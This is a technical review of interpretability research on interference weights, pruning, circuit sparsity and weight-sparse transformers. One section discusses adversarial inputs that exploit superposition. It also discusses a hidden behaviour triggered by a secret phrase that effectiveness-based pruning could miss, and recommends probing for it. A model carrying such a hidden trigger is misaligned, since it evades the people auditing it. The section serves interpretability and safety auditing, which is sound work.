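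This also explains why training leaves the weight in place. If the model gives a token probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1 when the token comes next and p when it doesn't. If the other paths keep the probability of "utions" at one in 100,000, the slope is only 0.00001 when another token comes next, so training hardly changes its logit. Correcting the weight by changing the 256 numbers for "IN" would also disturb thousands of other connections.

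Large interference weights may be most common between features that never occur together, since overlap between them does little harm. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model with two groups of 100 features, where only one group could be active at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative.

When Turner and colleagues sorted the direct weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top of the list and "E" rose to second place. "T" came first, and it follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top weights also led to plausible endings in capital letters.

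But there was no obvious place to draw a line between effective and ineffective weights. The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" varied continuously over ten orders of magnitude, and the median was 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. The weights themselves varied much less in size, with the median about a third as large as the largest.

### When large weights are useful

Sometimes the largest virtual weights are helpful. For example, the largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text connected it to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppressed Latin-script tokens such as "European". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changed the list.

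The results were less clear-cut for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights connected it to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved these weights down the list, but other harmful weights remained mixed in with the helpful ones. A harmful weight can be effective when it promotes a token that is plausible but usually wrong.

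A third feature was active mainly on newline characters, especially in repeated declarations in code. Its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text, which suggests it depends on position. The direct weight from the newline token was weak, and the strongest negative weights came from other whitespace tokens, even though some of these also activated the feature slightly.

Position mattered little because it also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. Across 271 texts, a line fitted to the two inputs had a slope of −0.993, so when one rose by 1, the other fell by about 1. Their sum never exceeded about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

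The feature's main positive input comes from attention to tokens such as "public" and ");", which indicate that the text is code. This input is about the same on newlines as on other whitespace. Suppose the feature needs a total input of 1 to turn on, and attention supplies 1.2. A direct weight of 0.05 from a newline brings the total to 1.25, so the feature turns on. A direct weight of −0.8 from a space brings the total down to 0.4, so it stays off.

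The direct connections from tokens therefore work mainly by blocking the feature at the wrong tokens. The effectiveness ranking put the negative whitespace weights and the small newline weight near the top, but someone looking for the largest positive weight would miss them.

### How many weights can be removed?

Turner and colleagues deleted virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring. The full model had a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens.

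| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.00015 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

Removing 85% of the weights increased loss by only about 1.4% of the model's advantage over uniform guessing. Deleting weights by size did far worse at every density. It also did worse in each of the six families taken separately, except among the negative weights from features to logits.

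The result is much less sparse in absolute numbers. Keeping 15% leaves about 17 times as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original's parameter count, badly damaged the predictions.

In a sample of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training puts strong pressure on a harmful weight that greatly changes the predictions, but little on one that barely changes them.

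### Are half the weights really helpful?

The evidence against hidden sparsity comes from a separate random sample of 7,765 weights. Turner and colleagues measured how helpful each weight was over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% lowered the loss, about 40% raised it and 12.7% had no effect. If the same share holds across the whole model, about 158 million weights are helpful, more than 50 times the number of parameters in the original.

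However, a count of helpful weights is weak evidence that the computation depends on them all. A connection that exists only because of overlap still raises or lowers some probabilities, and some of those changes will help slightly by chance. If chance alone decided this, helpful and harmful weights would be about equally common. The measured values were centred near zero and roughly symmetric, so many of the helpful weights may help only by chance. Under Olah and colleagues' first definition, these would still be interference.

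Tens of percent of the weights were still helpful when counting only those whose effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. But with a billion tokens, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. The model's entire advantage over uniform guessing, spread evenly over all the virtual weights, is 0.000000015 nats per weight.

An estimated 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. This concentration is stronger evidence for hidden sparsity than the count is, but 2.43% is still about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate is also uncertain because 2.43% of the sample is only about 190 weights.

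The harmful weights do appear to make the model meaningfully worse. In the sample, their total harm was about a thirteenth of the helpful weights' total benefit. Scaling this up to the whole model suggests that removing them would lower the loss by about half a nat per token if their effects added up. That would be a large improvement, but they can't be removed on their own in the original model, because changing the parameters behind one virtual weight also changes many others.

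The effects of removing single weights probably don't add up, though. Like any single ablation, removing one weight at a time can overrate connections that cancel each other, such as the newline feature's two position inputs, and underrate redundant ones. Turner and colleagues warn about such joint effects. The learned rankings of Arora and colleagues are one way to account for them, but so far only in the toy version of this problem.

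### Overlap that does useful work

Some connections created by overlap are useful in their own right. Suppose two words always appear together and a network stores both in a single dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. The virtual weights are then

```
0.5  0.5
0.5  0.5
```

The input (1, 1) produces the output (1, 1), and half of each output value comes from the other word. Deleting the off-diagonal weights would halve both values. The arrangement fails only when one word appears alone, because the input (1, 0) produces (0.5, 0.5).

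*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with real text. The researchers trained networks to compress and recover a record of which words, out of 10,000, appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often occur together received similar directions, so "December" helped the network recover "Christmas". A ReLU still removed much of the interference that would have produced words not in the passage.

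Narrow layers and weight decay both encourage this arrangement. Storing 10,000 features, each with its own full-strength direction, requires squared weights that sum to about 10,000. If the features are so strongly correlated that they vary along only 200 dimensions, a linear solution can recover them with a sum of about 200. Real text only approximates this condition. Turner and colleagues trained without weight decay, but their model has to fit thousands of tokens into 256 dimensions, so some of its weak helpful connections may reflect real correlations in language rather than luck.

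### Is the basis to blame?

Turner and colleagues suspect that no other way of scoring the weights would give a much sparser model. They attribute this to the basis, the set of tokens, positions and features that the virtual weights connect. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 2,000 can begin one, and the model has learned that a beginning usually follows an ending. Expressing this rule as connections between individual tokens takes two million weights, but adding one unit for "a word has just ended" reduces that to 3,000.

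None of the two million weights in this example is interference, so filtering them out would damage the rule. The model's transcoder features and attention heads may cause similar problems, because several of the features respond to more than one thing and the heads probably do too. But this explanation is a conjecture until someone finds a basis in which the model is sparse. The example of "IN" and "utions" doesn't depend on the choice of features, since both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

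Recovering the ideal weights mathematically may also be difficult. One approach would treat the observed weights as a compressed sum of a larger set of sparse ones, but this fails in an example from Olah and colleagues. In the example, a network has to double two features that are never active together. It stores one as positive values and the other as negative values of the same number, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would wrongly give 4.

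Methods that split a network's parameters into simpler parts often assume that the parts add up to the original parameters. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether these methods can separate interference from intended connections in a network where the interference is known.

### Can safety research ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably concentrate on the real weights, because interference is essentially noise rather than something the model has learned to do. They are not fully convinced, and they suggest that the answer may determine whether a global analysis of a model's circuits is possible.

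The clearest reason for doubt is that an attacker can choose inputs that make small interference weights add up. Suppose 50 unrelated features each have an interference weight of 0.1 on some output. If two of them are active at strength 1 on a normal input, they add 0.2 to the output. An attacker who activates all 50 at strength 0.5 adds 2.5.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea in small linear networks that had to identify which class had the most evidence in the input. For a given attack size, the input change that most favours class k over class j is proportional to

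Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and the w's are the directions from which the network reads each class. The formula therefore predicts an attack entirely from the weights. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the prediction, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

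Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how attacks would affect the classes not directly involved, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The two-dimensional classifier is an extreme case, since it was much less accurate on ordinary images (59% against 89%). They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes exist.

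*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also links adversarial examples to superposition in toy models and in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. However, the ResNet18 experiments could not control superposition directly. None of these experiments tested attacks on language models.

Filtering by effectiveness could also remove a real mechanism that rarely operates. Suppose that once in every billion tokens, a weight adds 3 to the logit of a token whose probability is 50%. Its true effectiveness is about 1.1 billionths of a nat, just enough to keep it among the top 15% in Turner and colleagues' model. But a sample of 537 million tokens has about a 58% chance of containing no such case, and the weight would then score zero and look like interference.

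A hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase would be even harder to find, because ordinary text might never contain the phrase. Turner and colleagues tested their pruned models on ordinary held-out text, where removing such a behaviour would hardly change the loss. For safety work, researchers would also need to compare the pruned and full models on text designed to provoke rare behaviour. They could then trace any difference to the weights that the filter had removed.

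## How sparse is the computation inside dense language models?

A language model may need only a few hundred neurons to complete one kind of sentence correctly, out of the hundreds of thousands available for every token. But across many texts, a single neuron can depend on thousands of earlier ones. These findings are consistent with each other and with the dense virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' tiny model. Studies that seem to disagree about sparsity usually differ in what they count as an edge, how they measure edges or what cutoff they use.

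### A few hundred neurons for one task

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 per token. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many the model needs to make a verb agree with its subject, such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons preserved the preference almost perfectly, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. A neuron kept at two positions in the sentence counts as two, and the attention heads, which kept working normally, are not counted.

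The scores come from a variant of attribution patching called RelP. It makes the model linear around one input by fixing the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their values for that input. Many neurons also multiply two numbers, a and b. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 2ab, which is twice the product, so RelP halves both gradients.

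Earlier studies concluded that neurons make poor circuits, partly because they analyzed each MLP layer's output instead of the neurons inside it. Each neuron writes to all 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream, so one active neuron appears as thousands of small changes in that output. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With RelP, neuron circuits were also about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

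The evidence about edges is weaker. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and scored each edge by how much of the output flowed directly from one neuron to another. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but also say there are no more than 500,000 candidates per example. A fully connected circuit of 200 neurons has only 19,900 edges. Their test also removed a neuron only when it had no incoming or no outgoing edges left and, as described, didn't cut individual edges between the remaining neurons. It therefore shows that edge scores help to choose neurons, but not that the discarded edges are unimportant.

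They also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On this question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. They then took one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 and multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 such questions. For most questions, this was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron clearly influences whether the model names the capital, but the test doesn't show that the other 256 are unnecessary.

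Neurons are a better basis in late layers than in early ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found many features that closely matched a single neuron in both input and output. These features made up over half of all feature activations in late layers but were rare in early ones. Keeping only the 50 or so most active neurons and adding a trained linear correction changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did.

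However, neurons did badly on fine distinctions. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. A task that depends on such phrases may need many more neurons than features.

### How many inputs does one neuron need?

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier components determine one neuron's activation over a varied collection of texts. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen2.5-0.5B. An edge in their study is the direct contribution of an earlier neuron, or of one dimension inside an attention layer, to a later neuron's total input. If the earlier component has activation c and writes along direction u, and the later neuron reads along direction w, the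 contribution is

c(w · u) / Z

where Z is the normalisation factor. They rank the edges by how much this contribution varies across texts:

R = (w · u)² Var(c / Z)

The dot product w · u is a virtual weight, so the score works much like Wanda's. It uses the variance of activations instead of their size because the test preserves every component's average contribution.

Knittel and Pfister kept the top-ranked edges into a neuron and replaced the other contributions with their averages. Keeping the top 5% was enough to identify when the neuron was clearly active, with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers. Keeping a random 25% gave an AUC of only about 0.7 to 0.86. In three of the five models, ranking edges by the virtual weights alone worked almost as well as using the full score in the layer they tested. So weights can be a good guide to influence in a full-sized network, at least after multiplying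 the right matrices together.

But a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 43,008 possible sources, so 5% of the edges is still about 2,150. The neuron has only 768 incoming weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, 5% is nearly 19,000 edges, compared with 1,600 incoming weights. The dependencies are sparse relative to all possible virtual connections, but listing them takes more numbers than listing the original weights.

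Errors also build up when the inputs to all neurons in all layers are masked at once. The researchers masked them this way and compared their ranking with one that kept the most variable components. Their ranking lost most of its advantage when they kept between 5 and 10% of the edges in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the two larger ones, and between 15 and 25% in Qwen. All these results show that the chosen edges are sufficient, but not that they are necessary, because a few neurons can replace others that carry similar information.

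Far fewer edges matter for any one token. If a neuron depends on 10% of the earlier neurons, but only 5% of those are active, then about 0.5% of the earlier neurons are active inputs to it. For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small, that is roughly 170 neurons instead of 3,400. The researchers checked this by replacing all but the top 5% of earlier activations with a typical inactive value, which hardly changed the results.

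### Does training make the computation sparse?

Some of this sparsity could come from the method or the architecture, in which case an untrained network would have it too. To check, Farnik and colleagues compared trained Pythia language models with copies whose weights they had reset to random values. They used a pair of sparse autoencoders, one before an MLP layer and one after it, and defined an edge as the derivative of a feature after the layer with respect to a feature before it. These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix. Each autoencoder allows 32 active features per token, so each token has at most 1,024 edges. They counted how many exceeded cutoffs such as 0.01.

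The trained models always had sparser Jacobians than the random ones. The difference was small with ordinary autoencoders and much larger with autoencoders trained with a penalty on dense Jacobians. The penalty therefore reveals structure that the language models learned, although a single MLP layer is a small part of a model.

Derivatives can miss the effects of large changes, such as when a unit is saturated, but they rarely did here. When the researchers lowered an input feature by 1 (active features typically had a value of about 2.5), the derivative predicted the size of the output change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. Most relationships between single features were nearly linear.

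Attention can become far sparser if the model is retrained. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) counted an edge whenever one token received information from another through one attention head. They added a gate to every edge. Each gate opens with a probability that depends on the two tokens, and blocks the edge completely when closed. They then trained the model to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping its loss below a target.

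GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Each GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible edges in a 64-token text, so 0.22% is only four or five. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. On several tasks, the circuits that explained 90% of the logit difference had between 5.4 and 97 times fewer edges in the sparse models than in the original models.

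When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the smallest circuit that Draye and colleagues found had 61 of the original model's 144 heads, but only nine after retraining. This shows that the task doesn't require dense attention. It doesn't show that the original attention was already sparse, because the model could have learned a different solution during retraining, as it could when retrained after pruning. The original model seems to have spread the computation across many heads, although the researchers ranked heads by their separate effects, which can make a circuit larger than it needs to be.

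### Few direct edges, many total effects

A direct effect reaches its target without passing through any other unit in the graph, while a total effect includes every route. A network with few direct edges can still have total effects almost everywhere. Suppose each layer has 4,608 features, and each feature directly affects ten random features in the next layer, or 0.2% of the possible connections between neighbouring layers. If every edge passes on 30% of a change, changing one feature has the following effects on average.

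| Layers later | Features affected | Share of the layer | Effect along one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 99 | 2% | 9% |
| 3 | 892 | 19% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 3,944 | 86% | 0.8% |

The number of affected features grows almost tenfold per layer until paths start to meet at the same features. The cutoff matters as much as the number of layers. Counting only paths that carry at least 5% of the original change gives 109 affected features, while a 1% cutoff gives about 1,000 and a 0.5% cutoff gives nearly 5,000.

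Arora and colleagues found that ranking edges between neurons in Llama by direct effect gave better circuits than ranking them by total effect. They isolated the direct effect by blocking gradients through the MLP layers between the two neurons.

The best-known evidence of dense computation measures total effects. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells instead of text. Each of the model's 18 layers has a sparse autoencoder with 4,608 features. Kendiukhov ablated 30 features at each of four layers, one feature at a time, and recorded how all later features changed in 200 cells. The study describes the resulting graph as dense, but the shares in the last column, calculated from the number of later features, are small.

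| Layer of the ablated feature | Later layers | Average features changed | Share of later features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 2.5% |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 3.7% |
| 15 | 2 | 615 | 6.7% |

In a second model, scGPT, the shares were between 6 and 10%. (For Geneformer, the study also gives a total of 52,116 edges, less than a third of the 165,000 that these averages imply.)

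The cutoff selects edges more for consistency than for size. An edge counts if the average change is more than half the standard deviation across cells and the change has the same sign in over 70% of cells. A feature that falls by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001, can pass, while one that falls by 1, with a standard deviation of 3, fails. Many of the counted edges could therefore reflect small changes.

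Kendiukhov had chosen the 120 features because they had clear biological meanings, which might have made them unusually well connected. In a follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated all 4,065 active features at layer 5 and measured the effects at layers 6, 11 and 17. Ablating a feature changed an average of 343 of the 13,824 features in those layers, or 2.5%. That is 114 per layer, almost the same as the 116 in the first study, so the choice of features made little difference to the average. The number of edges per feature varied widely, from zero for eight features to 2,138 for one.

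The follow-up used only 20 cells for each feature. With so few, a change that varies randomly around zero would pass both conditions roughly 2% of the time, so some of the edges may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the first study's results, because random variation almost never produces such a large average over 200 cells.

Indirect paths can't explain all these effects. In the follow-up, ablating a feature changed an average of 171 features (3.7%) in the next layer, but only 63 in layer 17. Effects presumably become too weak or inconsistent to meet the cutoff as they move through the layers. Some of the changes may also be interference, because the 4,608 features share 1,152 dimensions and ablating one changes any later feature whose direction overlaps with it.

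### A task learned with dense weights

Training sometimes produces a solution that really is dense. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks with 100 on-off inputs, typically with three on at a time. For each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, the network had to compute whether both were on. It had only 1,000 neurons, too few for a separate one per pair.

Theorists had designed a solution in which each neuron connects to only a random subset of inputs. The trained networks used every connection instead. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others.

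For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Neurons in group A have a weight of 0.1 on both inputs, and those in group C have −0.25 on both. Neurons in group B1 have 0.1 on the first input and −0.25 on the second, and these weights are swapped in group B2. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, the neurons' activations are as follows.

| Inputs on | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
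|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column gives the right answer in every row. Averaging over the many neurons in each group removes much of the noise from other active inputs. The same neurons form different groups for every other pair. Even with enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron, training produced the dense solution.

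Newgas explains this by comparing how noise grows in the two designs. With s active inputs, m inputs in total and d neurons, the variance of the error is roughly proportional to s²/d in the dense design and s/(√d log²m) in the sparse one. The dense design should therefore have the smaller variance when s is below √d/log²m. But these formulas leave out constant factors, and they don't establish which design is better at the size tested. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and natural logarithms, the limit is about 1.5, which is below the three active inputs Newgas used. The "sparse" design would also connect each neuron to about 67% of the inputs.

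Weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, is another possible explanation. If 100 neurons carry the same signal, reading one of them with a weight of 1 gives a squared weight of 1, while reading all of them with weights of 0.01 gives a total of 0.01. The neurons' incoming weights serve all 4,950 pairs, so sharing them adds little to the penalty. A network with random, untrained incoming weights also learned to combine its neurons in a similar way, which suggests that dense solutions are easy to reach from an ordinary starting point.

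The toy task has unrelated inputs and a very large output layer, so it can't show how often language models use such circuits, but it does show that dense weights aren't always noise around a sparse circuit.

### Why do the answers differ?

The table compares what each study counted. The percentages have different denominators, so they don't rank the networks by sparsity.

| Study | What counts as an edge | Effect | Cutoff | Edges kept or found |
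|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | One neuron's contribution to another on one prompt | Direct | Largest contributions | About 100,000 among 1,000 chosen neurons |
| Knittel and Pfister | A component's contribution to a later neuron over many texts | Direct | Largest variances | 5% for single neurons, more for a whole model |
| Draye and colleagues | Attention from one token to another in one head | Direct | Gate open | 0.22 to 0.44% after retraining |
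| Farnik and colleagues | Derivative between two active features on one token | Through one MLP layer | Values such as 0.01 | At most 1,024 per token |
| Kendiukhov | Change in a later feature after an ablation | Total | Consistency across cells | 2.5 to 6.7% in Geneformer |
| Newgas | Non-zero weight | Direct | None | All |

Measured sparsity can differ greatly depending on whether a study looks at one input or many. The autoencoders for the largest Pythia model have 65,536 features on each side of the MLP layer, which makes about 4.3 billion possible pairs. One token can use at most 1,024 of them, but if every token used different pairs, about 4.2 million tokens would use them all. A model can therefore be extremely sparse on every token and still use every connection over a large dataset.

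How sparse the computation looks depends on the basis, even when the network and its inputs stay the same. The toy network uses all 100,000 of its incoming weights. If we treat its 4,950 outputs as the units instead of its neurons, each depends on two inputs, so a diagram needs only 9,900 edges. That diagram describes what the network computes but omits the noise from other inputs, which is also part of the network's behavior. The neurons aren't sparse even on a single example. With three inputs on, about 42% of the neurons have a weight of 0.1 on all three, and all of those neurons are active.

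A cutoff could hide this dense computation, as it did for the majority vote among 1,001 inputs. When only the two inputs of a pair are on, about 560 neurons produce the answer together. Each contributes less than 0.2% of it, so a 1% cutoff would remove every edge from the neurons to the output.

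## Can a network be rewritten so that its weights can be read?

Researchers can make the weights of small networks much easier to read, but the methods so far require more compute, reduce accuracy or cover only part of the network. Some researchers train a new network with almost all its weights at zero. Others keep an existing network and either describe it in different units or split its weight matrices into simpler parts. All these approaches use data or interventions to decide which weights count, so reading a network and intervening on it differ only in degree.

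### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, starting with dense weights and making them sparser over the first half of training. After every update they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Choosing weights by size is safer here than when pruning a finished network, because the remaining weights can adjust after each cut. A zeroed weight can also return if a later update makes it large enough.

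With so few weights, each unit connects to only a handful of others, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units. To check whether this made the computation simpler, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each one, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream.

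Every node gets an on-off switch, and switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. The edges of the circuit are the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes.

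Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. Making a model wider without adding non-zero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

Removing weights from a trained network may not simplify it in the same way. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image-recognition transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

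### How one network closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in two steps:

- The first MLP layer produces two numbers at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- An attention head in a later layer uses the first number to find the quotation mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

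For example, if the opening mark has an attention score of 6 and 50 other tokens score 0, the mark gets 89% of the attention. A double mark has a value of 1 and a single mark has a value of −1, so the head outputs 0.89 after a double mark and −0.89 after a single mark.

This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without task data.

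Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. This suggests two ways to make it fail. With a threshold of 0.07, two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, so the model correctly closes a nested list with two brackets. Among 40 tokens the average drops to 0.05, and the model should close the nested list with only one. An extra open bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two.

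Both attacks worked. The long lists also caused mistakes in the unpruned sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. The attacks are better evidence for the circuit than its low error on the original task, because the researchers predicted these mistakes from the circuit and had not used them to find it.

Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". Each circuit covers every input in one task, but its nodes may do other things outside that task. Only some nodes had the same meaning across all the training data. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests single weights over the whole training distribution. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers passed its tests, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

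### The cost, and a bridge to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the irregular calculations that scattered weights require. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still says it is difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

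To get around this, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention or MLP layer, a "bridge" translates the activations of one model into those of the other. Training penalizes changes in the predictions when a run starts in one model and switches to the other through a bridge.

They then changed one channel in the sparse model from its value for a double quotation mark to its value for a single one. Translating this change into the dense model sharply raised that model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

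These results show that the translated directions influence the dense model's answers, but not that the dense model computes those answers through the same connections as the sparse model. A sparse model could match the dense one at each bridge while computing the steps between bridges differently. The training runs crossed between the models only once, although a four-layer model has 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense layers.

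### Can a small, readable circuit be wrong?

A researcher who repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories found that the pruning step can produce misleading circuits. The main result mostly replicated. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but they failed several tests of whether they matched the full model.

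The first test used a nonsense task. After an opening such as "when Rita smiled,", the circuit had to predict "when" instead of "she", and after a man's name it had to predict "is" instead of "he". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these wrong words a probability of about 95%, compared with about ten nodes for the real pronoun task. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a task the model was never trained to do.

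A search can succeed at this because it has so many options. A network with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ possible sets of 30 nodes. Removing most of the network at random would usually ruin the output, but an optimiser can search for a rare set of removals whose side effects produce the desired answer.

The circuit for the real pronoun task also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit had no nodes for controlling where the head attended, so it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the only values the head copied were large on names and close to zero elsewhere.

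Pruning changed what some nodes represented. One was active on men's names in the full model but on women's names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning, so it could not have played that role in the full model.

The most practical test used sentences such as "when Leo fell, Mia helped him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. The two names in the pruning data always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed with the wrong rule of choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. Many of these found only the second-name rule, and their circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right and 89% of the others, so it may use the second-name rule a little but can't depend on it.

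Normalisation can also let a circuit match the full model's output with far fewer nodes than the model uses. Suppose 100 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the residual stream has a size of 50. Dividing by that size gives 10/50 = 0.2. A circuit with one such node and a stream of size 0.5 also gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. When the researcher fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation was not the only problem.

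The replication replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, even though the pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes with averages. The tests therefore don't show how often the original circuits are wrong. The researcher also does not reject weight-sparse training.

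Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test which requires that the result stay the same when an irrelevant node takes any value it has in normal use. They argued that setting these nodes to their average values instead was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, since unnatural activations should usually harm performance. The nonsense task weakens that argument, because an optimiser selects the unusual ablations that help performance.

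A reader who works on parameter decomposition reported the same problem with other circuits. As a remedy, the reader suggested deleting random parts of the network outside the circuit, or parts chosen to do as much damage as possible, instead of deleting everything outside it at once.

### Reading the connections between features

Researchers can also leave the network as it is and change the units they analyze, for example to transcoder features. WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights*, uses the virtual weights between these features to describe what activates each one. For each feature, it first looks for tokens whose embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the start of the network, align unusually well with the direction the feature reads. It then looks for unusually strong connections from earlier features and adds the tokens that describe those features. Finally, it runs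 the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The last step is necessary because some of the strong connections are only interference. If the connections from a layer of 16,384 features followed a normal distribution, about 22 would pass the method's cutoff of three standard deviations by chance.

In Gemma-2-2B, a feature in layer 20 responds to the word "all". The tokens that align best with the feature are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all" and don't activate it. But one of its strongest connections comes from a layer 18 feature whose best-aligned tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", so WeightLens can find the right description through that connection.

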